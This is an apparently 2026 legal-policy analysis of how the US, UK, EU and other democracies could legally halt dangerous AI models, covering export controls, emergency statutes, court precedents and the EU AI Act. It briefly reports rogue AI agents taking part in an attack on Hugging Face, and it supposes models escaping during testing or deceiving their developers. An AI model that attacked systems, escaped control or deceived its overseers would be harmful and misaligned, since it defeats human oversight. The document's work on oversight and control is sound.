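The government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act could speed up detection. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also allows voluntary agreements, which could let rival developers pause together without fear of an antitrust case. Such an agreement could be the closest thing to a sector-wide halt under existing law, but it would cover only companies willing to join.

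The Act no longer lets officials seize a data centre. Congress allowed its power to requisition property to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the Act's remaining powers are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and a further extension was due to end on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved that date to 11 December. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

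If Congress misses the new date, the priority and allocation powers will lapse until it acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that have no expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies from liability for obeying orders. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. The bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so officials could no longer use it on the president's judgement alone.

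### The National Emergencies Act of 1976

The National Emergencies Act sets out how a president declares an emergency, which makes powers in other laws available. The Act itself gives no one the power to stop anything. The president signs a declaration, names the laws to be used and can act the same day. The Act does not define an emergency. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents generally need two thirds of both houses.

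A president might not need a new emergency declaration for AI. Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and Trump declared one over foreign threats to information technology in 2019. In 2023, Biden relied on Obama's declaration to order rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Reusing a declaration avoids the public alarm that a new AI emergency would cause, though it saves little time because signing a new one takes minutes.

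### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in most of the emergencies they have declared. It lets them block or prohibit transactions when an "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The transaction must also involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

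IEEPA could support a same-day ban on a Chinese model in the United States, or on foreign customers who rent American chips to train their own. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model at home, because the president would have to argue that the threat began abroad. The president could point to the company's foreign investors, or to the risk that foreign spies would steal the weights, but the argument would be hard to make if the danger came from what the model itself might do.

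Congress also exempted personal communications and "informational materials", such as books, films and news, so that sanctions would not block the exchange of ideas. An AI model's answers are information in the ordinary sense, so the exemption might cover them. The government could argue that it protects only works that already exist, whereas a model generates its answer after someone asks. No court has settled this, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it equally unclear whether the exemption covers model weights sent abroad.

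### Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934

In a war or national emergency, section 706 lets the president close or take over radio stations. It also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. Congress added these devices in 1951 because enemy aircraft and missiles might have followed their signals.

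The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording could arguably cover most computers and data centres, since electronics emit radiation in that range. If a court agreed, the president could halt a whole sector in a day. But a server inside a building is of little use as a navigational aid, and the institute thinks officials are unlikely to try this. Another part of section 706 covers wire communications, which might include a data centre's internet cables, but the president must first proclaim a state or threat of war. Cutting the cables would end public access, though a training run confined to one site might continue.

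| Law | What officials could do | Likely speed | Access halt | Training halt | Sector halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence before foreigners get a model | Hours | Yes, if online use is an export | Only by excluding foreign staff | No |
| Defense Production Act | Put government work first, allocate chips | Hours to weeks | Possibly, by using up the chips | Possibly, by the same method | Untested, or by voluntary agreement |
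| IEEPA | Prohibit dealings with a foreign interest | Same day | Mainly foreign users and foreign models | Only with a strong foreign link | No |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Close or take over transmitting equipment | Same day | Possibly, by cutting connections | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| National Emergencies Act | Make other emergency powers available | Same day | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |

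### Presidential power without a clear law

A president who found none of these laws suitable might claim that the Constitution allowed an emergency halt anyway. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Fifty-five days later, the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

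Courts now usually begin with Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which divides presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. Power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Truman's seizure fell into this third category, partly because Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

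A presidential order to halt domestic AI training would probably fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has not decided the question. The president would have the best chance of winning in court if the danger was immediate and the halt was short. If Congress voted down a bill allowing such halts, the president could be in a weaker legal position than if nobody had proposed it.

### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

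Even when a president relies on a law, courts may refuse to read a large power into vague words. Under the major questions doctrine, a government that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to reject a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

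The U.S. Supreme Court read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more strictly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had used the Act's power to "regulate" importation to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because a tariff is a tax and none of the nine verbs in the relevant clause gives the president power to raise revenue.

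A president can still use IEEPA to forbid transactions after the ruling, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in the clause that lists the president's powers. That could help with an AI halt. But the Court described the clause as a way to sanction foreigners and control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, which would not help a president trying to stop an American training run.

Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for them, rejected any exception for emergency laws and quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. The main dissent would have made an exception for foreign affairs, so it is uncertain how many justices would apply the doctrine to an AI order with a national security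 purpose.

Judges might not consider a two-week pause for one model a major question, but they almost certainly would consider an indefinite halt to a whole industry one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation from Congress before any agency can run a general approval system for AI.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security.

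Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models and the text that people create with the models, but not the weights. Their main precedent is Daniel Bernstein's 1990s challenge to a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A judge held that the program's source code, which people can read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed but took no position on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so the case left no binding rule.

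Weights are more like object code, because they tell a computer what to do and nobody can read them as an argument or a story. A developer could answer that its staff chose how the model responds, much as an editor chooses what to print, or that researchers learn from studying published weights. The comparison to an editor seems stronger for a public chatbot than for an unfinished model that only engineers have used.

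A training halt would raise the weakest free-speech objection, since it would only stop computers from running calculations. Licensing the release of models would raise a stronger one, though Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow it if the process had proper safeguards. A sector halt that barred scientists from publishing their findings would be hardest to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

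The government came close to meeting that standard in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later, the government dropped the case because others had published similar information. An order against releasing open weights might likewise be useful only until someone else released a comparable model.

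### Hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away someone's property, which usually means notice of the reasons and a chance to respond. In an emergency, officials can often act first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately, partly because the owners could get a prompt review afterwards. The government could similarly order an AI halt first and hold a hearing within days.

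Secrecy would be harder to defend. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the government had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Lutnick's June letter, which gave Anthropic no reasons, might have failed a similar test if the models had stayed offline. A developer would also have to show that it had a legal right to continue the work. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define when that right begins.

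Compensation is less likely to delay a halt, because owners normally sue for it afterwards. The 1958 gold mine ruling already favours the government, and *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) strengthens its position on temporary halts. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking of property. Courts instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took.

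### Was the June 2026 directive lawful?

Anthropic obeyed the directive and did not challenge it in court. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the directive exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was little left for a court to block.

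Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory plausible on its face. The letter cited a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Congress also appears to have accepted the rule that giving technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. Weights are clearly technology, so the government could probably restrict foreign employees who handled them. Rozenshtein adds that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology.

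The first argument against the directive is that it does not fit the regulation Lutnick chose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military intelligence work for a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered people from every country and did not identify any military intelligence use.

A bigger problem is that a person using Fable receives answers but never sees the weights. The rules apply to the "release" of technology, and the department has said that potential access is not a release and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could respond that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, even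 though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the original program.

In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

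Critics also suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was already in court. Evidence of retaliation could invalidate an order that would otherwise be lawful. But starting with one company does not prove bad faith, especially when officials have a report about a flaw in that company's product.

The directive was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights, but its legality was doubtful for ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone it affected. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the attempt to control mere use of a model unprecedented. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the department couldn't rely on its own definition of an export.

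However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets companies challenge poorly reasoned orders. The drilling companies used that law to defeat the 2010 moratorium. A company fighting an export order would have to show that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that the government had only weak evidence of danger might not be enough to win.

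### How long the government took to act against TikTok

A lawsuit can block emergency restrictions, as it did when the US government tried to ban TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On 6 August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on dealings with ByteDance. The Commerce Department planned to stop new downloads from 27 September, but Judge Carl Nichols blocked that ban hours before it was due to take effect, 52 days after Trump's order. Nichols found that it probably violated IEEPA's exemptions for personal communications and informational materials.

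On 30 October a second judge blocked wider restrictions in a case brought by people who made videos for the app. Users of an AI model might bring a similar case even if its developer stayed silent, as Legion did. The 2020 orders never stopped the service, and President Biden withdrew them in June 2021.

Congress then wrote a law for the purpose. The House received a bill on 5 March 2024, and Biden signed a version of it 50 days later. The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would face large fines for supporting the app. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the deadline.

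TikTok went offline for American users on the night of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised to delay enforcement. When he took office on 20 January, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for nearly four weeks, but existing users could keep using it. A group of mainly American investors took over the US business in January 2026, about a year after the deadline.

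The TikTok case probably overstates how long the government would take to act in an AI emergency, because nobody thought a few weeks would decide the outcome and Congress built in time for a sale. But it shows that a clear law can survive a free-speech challenge that defeats an improvised order. A future president could still decline to enforce an AI halt, even if Congress wrote the law carefully.

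### Would existing powers be enough in a true emergency?

AI developers would probably obey a government order, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic did so in June even though the order's legal basis was doubtful. Breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and large developers also want government contracts. Few executives would want to keep a model running if officials had credible evidence that it might soon kill people.

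Judges might also let the order stand while they considered it. Lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs but paused their decisions, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, so the government could keep collecting the money until the Supreme Court ruled. The main tariffs lasted for 324 days after Trump announced them. A three-week AI pause could be over long before the last appeal. If Congress supported the halt, it could also approve the order afterwards, as it did with the bank closures of 1933.

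Courts are often reluctant to overrule officials' judgments about danger. In September 2026 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

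But in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under another law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The judge wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." Anthropic sued in this dispute but obeyed quietly in June, so officials can't assume that a company that cooperated once will do so again.

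Existing powers are weakest against a training run inside the United States by a company determined to continue. Export controls and IEEPA depend on a foreign connection, and section 706 would apply only if a judge treated a data centre as a kind of radio beacon. The Defense Production Act offers the best chance, but the criminal penalty for disobeying a Title I order is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but the company could then argue that the Act did not allow the order.

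The company could ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day. Its lawyers would argue that each day offline cost millions of dollars and let rivals move ahead. Government lawyers would need evidence ready, some of it probably secret and much of it from the company itself. If the danger was clear, the judge would probably let the pause continue for at least a few days. If experts disagreed, as they did about Fable, the training run could resume within a week.

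## Which powers do Britain, the European Union and other democracies have?

Most frontier developers are under the US government's jurisdiction, but no law clearly lets it stop their training. Other democracies often have relevant emergency powers but few frontier developers under their jurisdiction. The European Union can take a dangerous AI model off its market, and British ministers can make temporary laws in an emergency, but the training they would most want to stop usually happens in the United States.

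### Could Britain close a data centre under the Civil Contingencies Act?

British ministers have no standing power written for AI emergencies, though MPs debated a proposed one for data centres in June 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives ministers their broadest emergency power, which is to make regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can.

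The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare means deaths, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of transport, communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can happen abroad, so an AI model attacking British power stations would qualify wherever it was running. A foreign state's theft of a model's weights probably would not qualify, unless it threatened one of the listed harms.

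Ministers can make regulations only if the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and the regulations are urgently needed to deal with it. They can't normally duplicate powers they already have. But according to official notes on the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, they may do so if relying on existing law would risk serious delay, if finding out whether it covers the problem would take too long, or if it might not be effective enough. In an AI emergency, ministers would therefore not have to wait for lawyers to agree on whether an old statute covers a training run. The regulations must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

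The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations could therefore take effect the same day. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold.

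In a clear emergency, the regulations could almost certainly close a data centre. They can ban specified activities and let officials confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. They could also halt the whole sector, if ministers could show that stopping every developer was proportionate. Anyone who disobeyed would face at most three months in prison and a fine. That might not deter a determined company, but officials could also take over the site.

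Ministers would find it harder to show that an unfinished model was an emergency "about to occur". If a laboratory reported that its model was already trying to escape and could disable power stations, they would have a good case. If the model might become that dangerous after six more months of training, they would probably have to find another power or ask Parliament for a new law.

Parliament can legislate quickly too. In March 2020, it passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. Ministers relied on that Act and public health law during the Covid-19 pandemic instead of using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Scottish Government guidance describes emergency powers as "a last resort safety net" and warns planners that their use "cannot be guaranteed". The UK government has also invited comments on the whole 2004 Act in its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views*.

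### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission standing powers over general-purpose AI models, which it can use without declaring an emergency. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Enforcement starts a year later for models that were on the market before August 2025 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

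The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. It would normally begin by asking the company for information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board of national representatives first, and then allows it to demand access to the model and its source code.

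Finally, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to disable copies that customers already have. A company that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, this could exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

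The wording could allow the Commission to skip stages. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation raises serious concern, but the clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A company would probably argue that withdrawing a model without evaluating it first doesn't meet that standard.

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* just before enforcement began. The amendment kept the Commission's powers over models. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own models, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and some used by financial institutions.

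The amendment also allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion would pay up to about €4.1 million for each day it delayed. Daily penalties suit an emergency better than a single fine, which might come months after the danger.

Many high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or essential services, got an extra 16 months, until December 2027, to meet the Act's requirements. One requirement is that people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (the Act, quoted in Perez). This gives operators a way to stop a system but does not specify when officials may order them to do so.

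### How long would an EU withdrawal take?

A withdrawal would probably take months in an ordinary case. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials impose a measure, though they can skip this step in an emergency. The other times in the table are estimates.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Urgent procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the company | 2 to 6 weeks | Uses evidence already available |
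| Evaluation of the model | 4 to 12 weeks | None |
| Company's response | At least 2 weeks | Hours, or none |
| Commission's decision | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 5 days |
| Withdrawal of the model | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| **Total** | **About 2 to 5 months** | **About 2 to 8 days** |

The European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out this urgent procedure and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). By contrast, a company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

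The Commission needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, but a model could be dangerous even if its developer had followed every rule. Still, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so officials could often argue that the developer of a dangerous model had failed to do so.

There is also some doubt whether the Commission could give itself this power. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. They let the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that might lead to a fine. A company could argue that a power to ban a model before such proceedings begin is more than a procedural detail. But suing would not automatically suspend the ban, so the model would stay off the market unless an EU judge granted interim relief.

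The Commission may only need to threaten an order. In April 2024 it threatened to use the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to suspend a feature of the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok voluntarily suspended the feature two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw it permanently. An AI developer might respond to a similar threat within days, particularly if it had other business before the Commission.

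The Commission has moved more slowly in its first AI cases. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), ten days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

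On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents inadequate and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November, four months after OpenAI's admission, the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

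This pace does not show how fast the Commission could act in a crisis, because nobody had asked it to treat these incidents as an emergency and the attack was over before its powers took effect. But staffing could slow the Commission down. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A think tank cited by Christoph recommends at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

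The two investigations also raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts laboratory tests outside the Commission's authority. The Commission could reply that an attack on outside companies is no longer just a test, or that the developer already sells related models in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the EU could withdraw a finished model within days but could not use the same power to stop the training of a more dangerous one, even inside Europe.

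### How Italy stopped ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023

Italy used data protection law to stop a leading AI service three years before the US order of June 2026. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some customers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante announced the order on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

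The authority said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models and did not check users' ages. By 12 April it had published a list of required changes, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI added privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

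OpenAI therefore had the conditions for restarting in writing 12 days after the suspension became public, compared with 53 days for China's Ant Group. This probably helped keep the halt short. The authority could also set modest conditions, because a privacy notice is much easier to write than proof that a model is safe.

OpenAI complied with the suspension and did not challenge it in court. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million for the same conduct, and OpenAI appealed.

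The order covered only people in Italy, and many found ways around it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose during the same period.

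In January 2025 the Italian authority acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It asked for information on 28 January and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its latest model ten days before the order, so anyone with enough computing power could still run the model.

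Other European countries have similar laws, and Britain's data protection regulator can give a company just 24 hours to comply with an urgent notice. A specialist regulator can use these powers quickly because it can act alone, but it must find a problem with personal data. It could probably find one in many large models, but a court might object if the regulator's real concern was hacking.

### Why France's TikTok block was unlawful

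In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to let more recent arrivals vote in local elections. Within two days the French prime minister, Gabriel Attal, had ordered TikTok blocked there. The government said rioters were using the app to spread calls for violence. The territory's telecommunications operator carried out the block, which lasted about two weeks, until 29 May.

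Civil liberties groups and local residents asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. On 23 May its emergency judge refused because they had not shown that the matter was urgent enough. The full case took another ten months, and on 1 April 2025 the court ruled that the block had been unlawful.

The judges accepted that a government may shut off a social network in exceptional circumstances, even if no statute specifically allows it. The shutdown must be indispensable for dealing with especially serious events, and there must be no less restrictive measure immediately available. It may last only as long as officials need to find and introduce one. Attal had blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest continued, without tying the block to a search for alternatives.

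Under this reasoning, a French government could cut off access to a dangerous model for a few days while its developer repaired a safeguard, as long as the order stated this and set an end date. The ruling would offer less support for an open-ended pause, and it does not address training.

### How Canada lost its Emergencies Act case

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the federal cabinet make temporary orders in a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The government first used it on 14 February 2022, 17 days after lorry drivers and other protesters against Covid-19 restrictions began to occupy central Ottawa. Cabinet banned certain gatherings and let banks freeze accounts without a court order. Police cleared the streets within a week. The House of Commons approved the emergency declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked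 it two days later.

Later reviews disagreed. In February 2023 a public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the Act's high threshold. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it had not, because the protests, though disruptive, did not amount to a national emergency and police could have relied on existing laws in most places. He also found that the emergency measures had violated protections for free expression and against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026, almost four years after the emergency ended.

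The government had declared a type of emergency that requires a threat to national security, as Canadian intelligence law defines it. Canada's intelligence service had not found such a threat, though it advised ministers to invoke the Act anyway. As with the 2010 drilling moratorium, the government had gone further than its specialists' findings supported. A Canadian cabinet facing an AI emergency would be in a stronger position if its technical advisers had already put their conclusions in writing.

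The government might also declare a "public welfare" emergency under the Act, a category that covers accidents that endanger life or disrupt essential services. Such a declaration lets officials requisition property and lasts up to 90 days. An AI system that disabled hospitals might fit this category more easily than a definition written for spies and violent extremists.

In both France and Canada, the stop had ended long before a court ruled against it. A government that believed it faced a catastrophe might therefore accept the risk of losing in court later. But officials who have lost one such case may hesitate to order another stop, and a company may be less willing to obey an order it thinks is unlawful.

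### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization already provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, Perez notes. Under Article 60, the head of a central government agency can request a shutdown to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to companies that develop the technology, use it or offer it to the public, and they must comply unless they have a good reason not to.

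This procedure is quicker on paper than the British or Canadian one, because nobody has to declare an emergency or consult parliament. It might even cover a training halt in South Korea, since it applies to developers. But the harm has to be physical and urgent, so a model that threatened banks or sped up AI research would not clearly qualify. Companies could also dispute what counts as a good reason.

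South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order companies to stop breaking its rules. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

### What these countries could not stop abroad

The table shows what each power could do within the country or bloc that has it.

| Power | Who decides | Access halt | Training halt at home |
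|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, with later approval by Parliament | Yes | Yes, if serious harm is imminent |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Doubtful before release |
| European data protection law | National regulators | Yes, if personal data is involved | Only by limiting the use of personal data |
| French exceptional circumstances | Prime minister | Yes, briefly | Untested |
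| Canadian Emergencies Act | Cabinet, with later approval by Parliament | Possibly | Possibly |
| South Korea's Article 60 | Head of a government agency | Yes | Possibly |

These governments could close data centres on their own territory, but most of the largest known sites are in the United States. If Britain or the EU barred a model, its developer could keep training the next one in Texas or Indiana. The United States can do much more to its allies. Its June letter to Anthropic led to European users being cut off within hours.

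Halting access to a model in one country would reduce misuse by people there but would not protect the country from attackers elsewhere who could still use it. A European government would therefore have more reason to withdraw a model that was behaving dangerously inside European systems than one that foreign hackers were misusing.

The EU has some influence over American developers because they want to sell to its 450 million people. It could threaten to exclude a company from its market for refusing to fix a dangerous training method, and the company might change its methods everywhere rather than keep a separate version for Europe. But a company that believed it was close to a major breakthrough might accept losing European sales for a few months. The threat would probably work better for getting a company to fix a training method than for stopping its most important research.

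European officials might be better at detecting a danger than halting it. Developers that intend to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass a set threshold of training compute. The July rules also let evaluators demand access to weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. If officials found that a model was deceiving its developer, they could withdraw it in Europe within days. To stop its training in America, they would have to persuade the US government to act, and confidentiality rules might limit what evidence they could share.

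## What laws would have to be in place before a crisis?

A government that wants to stop dangerous AI within hours needs a law that has already settled the questions officials would otherwise argue about. No country appears to have a complete one. Legislators in Washington and London proposed several in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Sponsors of the best-known American bill cite the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass it, but the bill might not cover that attack.

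### What the law would have to settle

The law should first name one official who can order a halt, and a deputy for when that person is unreachable. Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five senior American officials without putting any of them in charge, as Perez points out, and the June order came from a sixth official, the Commerce Secretary. The law also has to specify what evidence justifies an order. It has to cover training and the use of models inside a company as well as public access, or a developer could withdraw its product and continue the dangerous work.

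Officials need evidence to make decisions, so they need the power to demand test results and logs and to question staff. They also need employees to feel safe reporting problems. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, according to Perez, but New York's AI safety law has no such protection.

The law should require developers to keep a working means of stopping each system and to practise using it, so that they can comply quickly. OpenAI had an automatic stop in September, but it failed when the company needed it.

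Four more provisions cover what happens after the order: a fast review, a condition for restarting, a rule on compensation and an expiry date. They do little to speed up the halt itself, but an official will sign an order more readily if a mistake can be corrected within days, and a company has less reason to fight the order if it knows how it can restart.

### What forty AI laws, standards and policies contain

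Perez's survey covers forty instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only these seven contain a binding requirement to stop.

| Law | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operators must suspend a high-risk system they think is dangerous, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers must cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that it has disabled the labelling of AI content |
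| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules |
| China's human-like AI measures, 2026 | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat |
| South Korea's informatization law | Agency heads can request an emergency shutdown |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The science minister can order a company to stop breaking the rules |
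| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and officials can suspend or recall a system after a serious incident |

Only the EU act, the Korean informatization law and the Vietnamese law target a system that is already running, and in the EU the private operator, not a public official, can press the stop button. The other four laws mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's use of it. None of the binding provisions targets the decision to develop a model. Companies' own frameworks mention halting development, but they are not binding.

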